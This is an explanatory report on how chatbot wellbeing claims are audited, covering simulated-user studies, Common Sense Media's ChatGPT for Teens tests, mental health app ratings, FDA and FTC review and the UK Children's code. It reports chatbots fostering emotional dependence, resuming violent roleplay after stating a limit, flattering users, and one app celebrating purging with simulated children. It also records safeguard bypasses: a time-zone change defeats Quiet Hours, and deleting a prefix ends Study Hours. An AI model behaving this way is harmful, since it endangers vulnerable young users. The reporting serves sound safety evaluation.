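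The grader scored concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on, so a test of single replies would have missed part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also made the models that played the user and graded the conversations. The researchers therefore tested Claude again with GPT-5 in both roles, and its average rose to 1.9. They still ranked Claude first, but they compared its new average with scores the other chatbots had received from Anthropic's models, and GPT-5 might have graded those chatbots differently too.

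The researchers also checked the AI grader against 27 clinicians. Its scores for individual replies correlated at 0.49 with a clinician's, while two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.41. The grader therefore seems about as reliable as a second clinician, which isn't reliable enough to settle whether a particular reply was harmful. An average over 90 conversations per chatbot is more reliable.

These scores don't show how often real users encounter such behaviour, because the researchers instructed the model playing the user to provoke failures. When they simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, the chatbots behaved significantly better.

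The organisation Building Humane Technology released HumaneBench, a wellbeing benchmark, in November 2025. It presents models with several hundred scenarios, such as a teenager asking about skipping meals to lose weight, and scores the replies on principles that include respecting users' attention, supporting healthy relationships and putting long-term wellbeing first. It also repeats the scenarios after telling the model to disregard users' wellbeing. This is useful for judging apps built on another firm's model, since the app maker writes the model's instructions. But the benchmark scores the model's replies and does not measure anyone's wellbeing.

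### ChatGPT for Teens

The most prominent black-box test of a company's promises concerns ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on August 18, announced protections that turn on when users say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates they are under 18. Parents with accounts linked to their child's could already get alerts in some high-risk situations, and OpenAI said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. It also promised break reminders and said ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

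That month, Torney and Radesky welcomed the commitments in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but asked how quickly alerts reach parents and how often the system fails to send one. They were writing for the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm. The institute published its own results on October 7 and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

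Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half from before the launch and half from after. Some protections held up well and others didn't.

| Safeguard | What testers found |
|---|---|
| No romantic or sexual roleplay | ChatGPT refused every such request, before and after the launch |
| No first-person violent roleplay | ChatGPT sometimes stated the limit and then continued the scene |
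| No implied feelings or emotional dependence | Little change. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and told a teen worried about overuse, "You don't have to stop talking to me" |
| Break reminders | Two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages |
| Quiet Hours, when parents can block access | The block worked unless the teen changed the device's time zone |
| Study Hours, when ChatGPT tutors instead of giving answers | The teen could delete a short prefix, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment |
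| Automatic move to teen mode | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in adult mode for seven days, even after testers said they were 13 |

ChatGPT generally didn't give testers instructions for self-harm or plans for restricting food. It was worse at pointing them to help. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource in 74% of its replies to these prompts after the launch, compared with 77% before. With 201 prompts, a three-point drop could easily be chance, but 74% is clearly below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires for severe harms. The share of replies that told the teen to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

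Replies also became about half as long, but harder to read. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teen felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. A company trying to make its chatbot less engaging might well cut follow-up questions, but in a crisis, a question may be the only way to learn how much danger someone is in.

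Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of teen mode from other changes to the model between July and September. It also didn't measure how consistently its graders scored replies. These weaknesses matter more for the claim that teen mode made things worse than for the claim that its safeguards often failed.

### Did the parental alerts fail?

To check the parental alerts, testers created more than a dozen accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. Posing as four teenagers, they talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert.

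Accounts that testers had used for weeks did better, but only slightly. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a second account, which produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

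OpenAI rejected the findings, saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It had told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. The testers then checked their records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation but did not say how many accounts were in each group.

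How much the test shows depends heavily on how many accounts had been properly linked for long enough. If alerts reached parents in half of such cases, the chance that five properly linked accounts would all produce no alert is about 3%, assuming the accounts are independent. If only one account had been linked for long enough, the lack of an alert would show very little.

OpenAI's explanation also fits the pattern in the older accounts. An account with weeks of disturbing messages has usually been linked for weeks too, so we can't tell from the results whether its history or the time since linking made the difference. But a three-hour delay can't explain an alert that came three days late. OpenAI also added the three-hour requirement to a help article only after reviewing the assessment, so a parent who linked accounts at bedtime in September would reasonably have expected the alerts to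 work that night.

Another test could settle much of this. Testers would link all the accounts at least two days before any sensitive conversation. A third would have no history, a third would have weeks of homework questions, and the rest would have weeks of messages about distress. Testers would then send the same explicit messages from every account. If only the accounts with a history of distress produced alerts, Common Sense Media would be right about how the system works. Testers could check the linking delay separately by testing new accounts one hour, four hours and two days after linking them. Ten or twenty accounts in each group would be enough to detect a large difference.

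If further tests also produced no alerts, outsiders still wouldn't know why. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that trained reviewers assess concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before any alert goes out, and that alerts may take "up to a few hours" to become available after accounts are linked. The software may never have flagged the testers' messages, or a reviewer may have seen them and decided against an alert, perhaps because the account looked like a test. OpenAI could find out by tracing each test account through its logs, from linking to the reviewer's decision. Outsiders would need access beyond the product itself to check OpenAI's findings.

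Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, also reports OpenAI's objection that a seven-day test was too short because its age prediction can take up to two weeks. That criticism is fair, but the August announcement said that users who "state their age" as 13 to 17 would move automatically, and many parents would take that to include telling the chatbot. OpenAI also says it deliberately made Study Hours easy to leave. On this point, the testers and the company agree about what the feature does and disagree only about what parents would expect from it.

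The third objection is that the test results seem to conflict with OpenAI's larger-scale data. In the tests, the share of replies that named a hotline when one was warranted fell from 33% to 23%, but OpenAI's data show ChatGPT displaying hotlines to under-18s more often over the same period. Both could be true. The overall trend depends on which topics teenagers raise, because hotline referrals in the tests fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. A count of hotlines displayed also includes unnecessary ones. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one. To resolve the disagreement, OpenAI would have to publish how often ChatGPT refers users to a hotline when one is warranted, broken down by topic.

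The tester's funding also matters. ABC News reports that Common Sense Media's funders include OpenAI, although Common Sense Media says its funders have no say in its work. Its announcement of the Institute lists the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest among the Institute's funders, and KRDO reports an annual budget of $20 million. Common Sense Media has also campaigned alongside OpenAI for a child safety measure in California.

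The group gave ChatGPT its worst rating and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it, even though the group receives money from OpenAI. Money from Anthropic, a competitor, could make the group harsher on OpenAI. Neither source of funding is a good reason to dismiss test results that other people can try to reproduce, but readers can't tell from one harsh report whether funding affects which products the group tests or how it words its ratings.

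### Mental health apps

The same group's May 2026 assessment of mental health apps compared products with very different designs and gave its worst rating to Wysa, which people download themselves. Testers posing as 13-year-olds found that it played adult sexual games with them and celebrated purging and rapid weight loss. Common Sense Media also reports that a teen could leave the app's suicide pathway by denying the problem once, and that the app did not follow up. The rating covers only the consumer app, not the separate service with human oversight that Wysa sells for young people.

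The two school-based apps, Alongside and Sonar, were rated low and minimal risk. When testers simulated a crisis, a real person contacted the test account's guardian and the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Common Sense Media later cited this response when it criticised ChatGPT's alerts. But in Sonar, trained people write or approve every message and the AI only assists them, so its rating is weak evidence of how safe a chatbot can be. Alongside does use a chatbot, and its software marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor who relied on the dashboard could have missed that student.

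The testers used three accounts for Alongside and one for each of the other apps. That is enough to show that Wysa can behave dangerously with a child, but not to estimate how often it does, or to be confident that Sonar would respond within 15 minutes on a busy night.

The apps assessment and the simulated-user study also seem to disagree about obsessive-compulsive disorder. Common Sense Media regards it as the clearest example of how a supportive chatbot can do harm, because reassurance feeds the compulsion that treatment tries to interrupt. Yet *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* gave chatbots their lowest scores for concerning behaviour with simulated users who had the disorder, and with users who mainly wanted reassurance. Perhaps the chatbots handled these conversations well, or perhaps reassurance does harm over hundreds of exchanges that isn't visible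 within ten.

### What short tests miss

Auditors can see how a chatbot behaves over weeks by studying real conversations, which users can donate without the company's cooperation. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from users and chatbots in *When Chatbots Accommodate*. Some came from Replika and Character.AI conversations that 92 users donated. Others came from a four-week study in which 110 people talked each week to a GPT-4.1 research chatbot that remembered earlier sessions.

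The researchers sorted users' messages into five types, such as distress about an event, distress about oneself and requests for help. They sorted the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation, and a combined category for pushback, boundaries and referrals. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would best explain observed behaviour, to estimate how likely each chatbot is to respond in each way when a user is in a given state. Chu and colleagues call this the chatbot's response policy. The method can't show what a company trained its model to do.

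When users expressed distress about themselves, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give advice or practical help, and 25 points more likely than Character.AI. Replika tended to ask questions and offer warmth. Character.AI had no dominant style, probably because its users talk to many different characters.

The change over time is more important for an auditor. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When their distress was about themselves, it also increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere instead of challenging what they said. A test on a new account would capture only the first week. An auditor who counted referrals could even rate the fourth week as safer than the first, although the chatbot was asking less about what was wrong. In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 also asked fewer questions of people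 with more depression, anxiety and loneliness.

The differences between companies are less certain than the change in GPT-4.1, because the conversations came from different kinds of study. People also chose which chats to donate, and a few extremely long conversations supply most of the Replika turns. The AI model that labelled the messages missed about two-thirds of the replies that two of the researchers had labelled as pushback, boundaries or referrals, so the figures understate how common those replies were. Still, a black-box auditor could borrow the central idea by keeping test accounts going for a month or more and checking whether the chatbot's responses to the same kind of distress change.

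### Is good conduct a fair proxy for good outcomes?

Black-box tests are much better at disproving claims about a product's features or conduct than at confirming them. A single violent scene that ChatGPT acts out on a teen account disproves the claim that it always refuses such requests. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic roleplay, which supports OpenAI's claim, but only for the requests the testers thought of. When they asked questions like "Are you cheating on me?", it played along as a partner. Such tests give almost no direct evidence about outcomes, because a simulated user has no mood or friendships for the product to affect.

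An auditor can use a chatbot's conduct as a stand-in for its effect on wellbeing only if there is evidence linking the two. Hospital inspectors, for example, can check whether staff wash their hands instead of waiting to count infections because researchers have already shown that handwashing prevents infections. A company might argue that people will probably be better off if a chatbot listens well, encourages them to see their friends and refers them to help when they need it, so an auditor could save the cost of a trial, but that argument needs similar evidence.

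There is little evidence linking a chatbot's test results to its users' wellbeing, and findings on the apps that Common Sense Media assessed don't provide it. Alongside got a good rating, but in a study of its students, a small reduction in distress after one month was no longer significant at three months, and the results for depression, anxiety and loneliness were largely null. Wysa got the worst rating, but in a trial of 68 people with chronic diseases, depression and anxiety fell over four weeks among those who used it but not among those who got nothing.

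Anyone who used the ratings to predict which app had better evidence of reducing depression would have picked the wrong one. But these results don't show that good conduct is useless. The Wysa trial was small and didn't study the teenagers the raters had in mind, and the Alongside study followed students over time without a comparison group. An app could also help most adults a little and still be dangerous for a 13-year-old with an eating disorder.

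To learn whether a chatbot's behaviour affects wellbeing, testers have to study one behaviour at a time, randomly assigning people to versions of the chatbot that differ in that behaviour. The few trials of this kind have mixed results. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship, so a test for flattery measures something that matters to users' lives. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot left people's emotional health no better than a month with a cold one. A benchmark that gave points for warmth would therefore have rewarded a behaviour with no detectable benefit to emotional health.

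Conduct is a better guide to rare, severe harm. Suppose a chatbot's replies led to one extra suicide attempt a year for every 100,000 users. If a year-long trial gave the chatbot to 4,000 people, the expected number of extra attempts would be 0.04, so the trial would almost certainly miss the effect. Testers could find out within days whether the chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. If it does, an auditor can reasonably fail the product on that evidence alone, without waiting for a trial. To approve a claim like Replika's "more social", the auditor would still need to know whether users see more of other people.

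## What does FDA review of medical software show?

A company that wants to sell an app as a treatment for depression in the United States usually needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. The agency reviews the trial evidence and settles the wording of the claim. Few outside checks on claims about mood are as thorough, but most chatbots, AI companions and wellness apps never go through this review.

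### How an app becomes a medical device

The same software can be a medical device or not, depending largely on what its maker says it is for. In its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the FDA says that devices include products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The agency infers the intended use from what the company says, how the product works and how it is distributed. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. For some low-risk devices, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements.

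Three invented slogans for one app show how these rules would probably apply:

| What the maker says | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "Helps you unwind after a hard day" | Not a device |
| "A coping skill each day for people diagnosed with anxiety" | A device, but the FDA doesn't enforce its requirements |
| "Treats major depression" | A device that the FDA reviews before sale |

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices generally don't need review before sale, while makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, have to prove safety and effectiveness without relying on a similar product. Mental health software is mostly in Class II, which has two main routes to market. In a 510(k) review, the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, called the predicate. If nothing similar exists, the maker can file a De Novo request. The FDA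 then sets "special controls" for the new type of product, such as clinical data, software testing and label warnings, and later products can use the first one as their predicate.

For a treatment claim, the FDA expects a trial plan that defines the patient group, the outcome measure and what improvement would matter to patients. Many people in mental health trials get better on a placebo, so the comparison group typically gets a sham app or an active alternative. Unlike a waiting list, a good sham matches the real product in everything except the therapeutic ingredient, including how long people spend on it.

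### Rejoyn's trial and label

In 2024, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app from the drug maker Otsuka and the software company Click Therapeutics, through a 510(k) review. Over six weeks, patients do memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and take short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The main trial randomly assigned 386 adults, all with major depression and already on an antidepressant, to Rejoyn or a sham app, which had a memory exercise with shapes and no therapy lessons.

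The trial's primary endpoint, the outcome its designers chose in advance as the main test, was the change after six weeks on a depression scale that clinicians score from 0 to 60. Scores fell by about 9.0 points with Rejoyn and 7.3 with the sham. The difference of 1.8 points narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

People using the sham app improved about four-fifths as much as people using Rejoyn. If Otsuka had reported only before-and-after scores, Rejoyn would have looked about five times as effective as the comparison suggests. The difference between the groups was roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and the trial had only about half the people it needed to detect an effect that small reliably. The app may well help a little, but this trial couldn't establish that.

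The FDA cleared Rejoyn anyway. Secondary measures favoured the app, and the investigators attributed no side effects to it. A regulator weighing benefits against risks can reasonably accept some doubt about a low-risk product that patients use alongside their normal care. An auditor has a narrower job. If Otsuka had claimed that Rejoyn would beat a sham on this scale at the 5% level, the auditor would have had to report that it didn't. Most patients probably don't know that FDA clearance isn't proof that a product works.

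Rejoyn's label is narrower than most wellness marketing. It covers adults aged 22 and over with major depressive disorder who take antidepressant medication, and it describes the app as an "adjunct to clinician-managed outpatient care". Otsuka can say that the app is intended to reduce these patients' symptoms of depression. It would have to go back to the FDA before selling Rejoyn as a replacement for medication, a treatment for teenagers or a cure for loneliness. Even dropping the prescription requirement from a cleared device would probably require a new submission.

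Click has since worked with Boehringer Ingelheim on CT-155, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker run by the maker of a wellness app, reports that the FDA cleared CT-155 on July 30, 2026 under the name Motivista. Like Rejoyn, Motivista isn't a conversational AI.

### Reports after launch and planned updates

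After launch, a device maker must report certain harms and product faults to the FDA, and patients and doctors can file their own reports. These reports can reveal rare dangers that a trial of 386 people would miss, but they can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

Software also changes after its trial. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. A maker can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews in advance. The plan describes the expected changes, how the maker will test each one and what test results it needs before release. The FDA also looks at the limits on automatic updates, how the maker will track performance and how users will learn about changes.

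For a depression chatbot, such a plan might let the maker switch to a newer language model if the new version detects a crisis in all 299 conversations of a secret test set. That result would support a claim that it misses fewer than 1% of crises. If the new version missed one, the maker would have to keep the old model or file a new submission. The plan could not cover adding a treatment for eating disorders, because that would change what the product is for.

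An auditor of ordinary chatbots could use the same idea. Under a written plan with a sycophancy limit, OpenAI would have had to either hold back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o or openly break the plan. But the plan would have helped only if someone had thought of sycophancy beforehand, and it wouldn't have shown whether users' lives were improving.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted from an AI therapist

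On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical therapy chatbot, built on a large language model, that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who had refused other therapy. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by then, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. Moen found that there were still none in late September 2026, when the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices.

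The committee wanted trials to use better comparators than waiting lists. It also wanted evidence beyond the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, including how well patients function in daily life and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. Members asked for trials with few exclusions, so that participants would resemble real patients. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that, for a version sold without a prescription, members wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

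Few existing studies of chatbots would satisfy the committee. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told the meeting that the chatbot had produced strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the same meeting that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Trainum's claim seems too sweeping, since the Therabot trial was randomised, although it compared the chatbot only with a waiting list.

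Committee members worried more about versions sold without a prescription, and most about a hypothetical one that would diagnose and treat several conditions in people who had never seen a clinician. Some people already use general chatbots in what sounds like a similar way. For children and adolescents, the committee wanted large trials designed for those age groups and continuous oversight by a clinician.

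The speakers disagreed about drift, meaning changes in a model's behaviour over time. Jacobson said models change so quickly that developers must test them continuously, while the FDA audits their testing. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, thought evaluating constantly changing systems was nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. She also argued that 510(k) review was the wrong route for these products and that the FDA should require randomised trials. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine drift before authorisation, and warned that companies might use an authorisation to protect themselves when users are harmed.

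Jacobson's proposal resembles an attestation engagement. It is probably the only affordable way to keep up with monthly updates, but it leaves the company in charge of the tests, so the auditor would need to rerun a sample of them independently.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on how it might regulate generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The agency stresses on its web page for the paper that the document is neither guidance nor a policy proposal and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

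The FDA's discussion paper would rate each software function on how far it directs or takes action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department carries a lot, even though the software only provides information.

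The FDA would judge how directive a reply is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make it less directive. Auditors could apply this rule to OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT helps people think through a breakup without giving a verdict. A reply that argues for leaving would count as a verdict even if it ended with "but it's your decision."

Testing would loosely follow the way medicine assesses doctors. The maker would first run the finished product through a large set of test cases covering ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, staying within its role and working equally well for different groups. It would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, from past patient records and conversations with trained actors up to a randomised trial. Graders, including any AI grader, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the company behind the underlying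 model. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI might not meet that standard.

Not every product would need a prospective trial. Skipping the trial may be sensible for software that checks drug doses, because a panel of experts can say whether an answer is right. It would be a mistake for claims about mood or loneliness, because no expert can tell from a transcript whether someone will feel less lonely in three months.

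Both test cases and monitoring after launch can reveal dangerous replies. The FDA asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks if the maker monitored the product more closely once it was on sale. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a trial covers only one version of a model, while monitoring covers every later version. Its clients would also save money before launch. The argument works well for safety but poorly for benefit. Clinicians who review a sample of conversations every month can see whether the chatbot is missing more crises, but they would need a comparison group to tell whether patients would have recovered without it.

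The paper also covers apps built on another company's model. Model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, such as known failures in healthcare and promises to announce updates, and app makers could refer to it in their own FDA applications. The app maker would still have to show that its finished product works. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the discussion paper leaves open whether developers' software counts as a device at all, which many of them need to know first.

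The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The comments gave conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks the FDA to leave out software that isn't legally a device. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a telehealth lobby group called for manufacturer accountability for products, change control plans, and sandboxes (supervised trial settings) run jointly by federal and state authorities. Formal guidance could be years away if the FDA moves as slowly as it did with earlier AI devices.

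### A pilot that lets devices in before authorisation

An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets selected manufacturers offer devices without prior authorisation to patients in a Medicare programme for chronic disease, provided they collect and report data on how patients do. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas. One is behavioural health, which includes depression and anxiety, according to *Access Unlocked Part 2*, a guide to the pilot by the law firm Manatt. AI tools can qualify if they are devices intended for clinician-supervised treatment, and patients must give enhanced consent.

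The first participant, announced in July 2026, was a glucose monitoring programme from Dexcom.

The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for the uses being tried.

The Medicare programme resembles an outcome audit in that it pays for measurable improvements in patients' health. But an app that has no effect could qualify for payment if there are no data on similar patients who didn't get it, because patients can improve for other reasons. In the Rejoyn trial, people given the sham app improved by more than seven points.

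### The wellness exemption

A company can avoid FDA review of a low-risk product by limiting what it claims. Under its general wellness guidance, revised in January 2026, the FDA doesn't intend to apply device requirements to such a product if the company claims only that it supports general health, for example by helping people relax, manage stress or sleep better. An app sold as a treatment for an anxiety disorder doesn't qualify, but one sold as help with everyday stress can, even if many of its users have an anxiety disorder.

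Speakers at the November 2025 meeting disagreed about whether this line makes sense. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash for stress and relationship problems, argued that such products are low risk and the existing rules work. He said Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them. Zuckerman replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Sneha Dave, who runs a patient group for young adults, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices.

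Hull is right that requiring a trial like Rejoyn's for every breathing exercise would be excessive. But a disclaimer doesn't change what people use a chatbot for, and the FDA can consider a product's design and distribution as well as its marketing. It could therefore treat some "wellness" chatbots as devices under existing law, although it has given companies little guidance on which ones would qualify.

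The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep their claims vague. The claim "helps you thrive" needs no FDA review, while "reduces symptoms in adults with major depression" does, although the second is far easier to test. If an auditor asked a wellness company to restate "lifts your mood" as a fall in PHQ-9 depression scores, the new claim might make the product a medical device. Claims about loneliness, life satisfaction or time with friends carry less of this risk because they don't have to mention a disease.

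### Who checks wellness claims

Wellness claims still fall under advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" before they make health claims. This means research that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their field accepts as reliable. Testimonials and customer satisfaction don't meet this standard. For most claims of a health benefit, the FTC expects randomised, controlled trials in people.

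In 2016, the maker of the brain-training app Lumosity agreed to pay $2 million to settle FTC charges that it had deceived customers. Its ads suggested that the games would help people do better at work and school and delay mental decline in old age. The company lacked adequate evidence that the games worked, so the FTC didn't have to prove they were useless.

Replika might struggle to meet a similar demand. It says that research supports its "more social" claim, and the FTC expects such research to exist and to show what the advertiser says it shows. Replika's two quotations from users would probably not meet that standard. "Helps you thrive" is safer for the company that uses it, because a court might treat it as puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague to prove or rely on.

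The FTC rarely checks a claim before consumers see it, and it has the staff to pursue only a few companies. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure and limit their companion chatbots' harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The FTC can demand internal information for a study like this without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Outside auditors would need the same information to check a company's claim about what its product is designed to do, but they can't force the company to provide it.

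State attorneys general can also sue over misleading claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

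These are allegations, and the cases may settle before a court decides whether they are true. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which could reveal what OpenAI knew about its safeguards. Even a complete victory for the states would provide little evidence on whether ChatGPT improves most users' lives, because the suits are about safety.

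### What an auditor can borrow

The most useful part of FDA review is that the maker must commit to a claim, a population and a primary endpoint before anyone sees the results. The label then limits the maker to advertising what it committed to. An auditor could likewise require Replika to name adults who score as lonely as its population and hours spent with other people, measured after three months, as its endpoint. If the trial succeeded, Replika could advertise that result for those adults, but it couldn't claim to help teenagers or to make people happier in general.

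Sham comparisons are harder to apply to general chatbots. Rejoyn's designers knew which ingredient they wanted to test, so they could build a sham app without it. A general chatbot gives advice, keeps people company and helps with homework, and its makers can't build a sham version without knowing which part of it affects wellbeing. A company could still test one feature at a time, or compare the chatbot with a journal or a conversation with another person.

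FDA-style review is hard to apply to general-purpose products. The FDA reviews a product for particular conditions in particular patients, and each digital mental health device it had authorised by late 2025 was for a specific condition. Testing ChatGPT this way for everything people ask it would take hundreds of trials. An auditor can avoid that by checking only the claims a company chooses to make, but the company would then have to drop the claim "helps you thrive in all the ways you want", because no affordable set of trials could cover it.

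Cost and delay are also serious obstacles. Pear Therapeutics, a pioneer of prescription apps, filed for bankruptcy in 2023 despite having three FDA-authorised products. Small companies told the advisory committee that long reviews and uncertain payment keep useful products off the market. OpenAI substantially updated GPT-5 two months after launching it, so a year-long review would often end when few people still used the model reviewed. For fast-changing products, an auditor would do better to approve a testing plan once and check regularly that the company follows it.

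An auditor also lacks the FDA's legal powers. The agency can keep a device off the market, inspect its maker and act against claims that go beyond the label, while a private auditor can only refuse to approve a claim. A refusal would matter more if buyers required an auditor's approval. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the committee that insurers currently favour prescription apps with FDA clearance and don't yet cover standalone conversational tools. School districts and insurers that buy wellness apps could similarly require audited claims before paying.

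## What do design codes for children show?

A law can make companies cooperate with private auditors, who can't compel them on their own. In September 2026, California passed a law that will require large makers of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. It builds on earlier design codes, which set rules for how companies build online services that children use. These rules apply whatever the companies say in their advertising. The best-known code is the UK's.

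### The UK code

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's code, took full effect in September 2021. It covers apps, games, social media and other online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if the company meant them for adults. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, enforces it. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the code creates no separate legal duties, but it is the main way the ICO judges whether a company has followed data protection law in its treatment of children.

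The code has 15 standards:

| Subject | Standards |
|---|---|
| Effects on children | Best interests of the child, impact assessments, harmful uses of data |
| Information and control | Age-appropriate application, transparency, parental controls, tools for exercising data rights |
| Data and settings | Default settings, data minimisation, data sharing, location, profiling |
| Product design and rules | Nudge techniques, connected toys, enforcing the company's own published policies |

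The first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, an idea from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. To apply it, a company writes an impact assessment before launch, setting out how it will use children's data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. Privacy settings must be high by default unless the company has a compelling reason not to do this. Location tracking and profiling should normally start switched off. A company also may not nudge children into giving up privacy, for example by making "Yes" a large bright button and "No" a line of small grey text.

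Most of these standards concern what a product contains, so an outsider can check them much as they would check a claim about a feature. The standard on harmful uses of data comes closest to addressing outcomes, since it directs companies not to use children's data in ways shown to damage their wellbeing. But it applies only after someone has shown the damage, and the code doesn't require companies to look for it.

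### What the regulator checked and what companies changed

Some companies changed their products before the ICO had to enforce the code. In the weeks before the code took full effect, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for teenagers, and TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening. Both companies were also under pressure in other countries, so the code may not have been the only reason.

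The ICO began a more systematic effort in April 2024, when it launched a strategy for social media and video platforms. Its staff went through the sign-up process on 34 platforms as a child would. According to its *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2024), the ICO looked at whether children's profiles were private, whether the platforms shared children's locations, and how they used children's data for advertising and recommendations, among other things. It has since reviewed ten popular mobile games, according to Mondaq's *The ICO rates the top ten most popular mobile games*.

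The ICO reports that X has since stopped showing adverts to under-18s and removed their option to share their location. BeReal, a photo-sharing app, stopped letting children post their precise location, and the messaging app Viber promised to turn off personalised advertising for them. In its *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025), the regulator counts ten platforms where it secured better privacy settings or confirmed that the existing ones were already good.

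According to Mondaq's *ICO continues to show teeth when it comes to protecting children's data*, the ICO has also issued two significant fines in quick succession, and the Information Commissioner has warned that asking users to state their own age isn't good enough.

### Did children become better off?

The changes have affected close to 5 million child users since April 2024, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). This figure measures how many children had their apps changed, but not whether they slept better, felt less anxious or met fewer strangers online.

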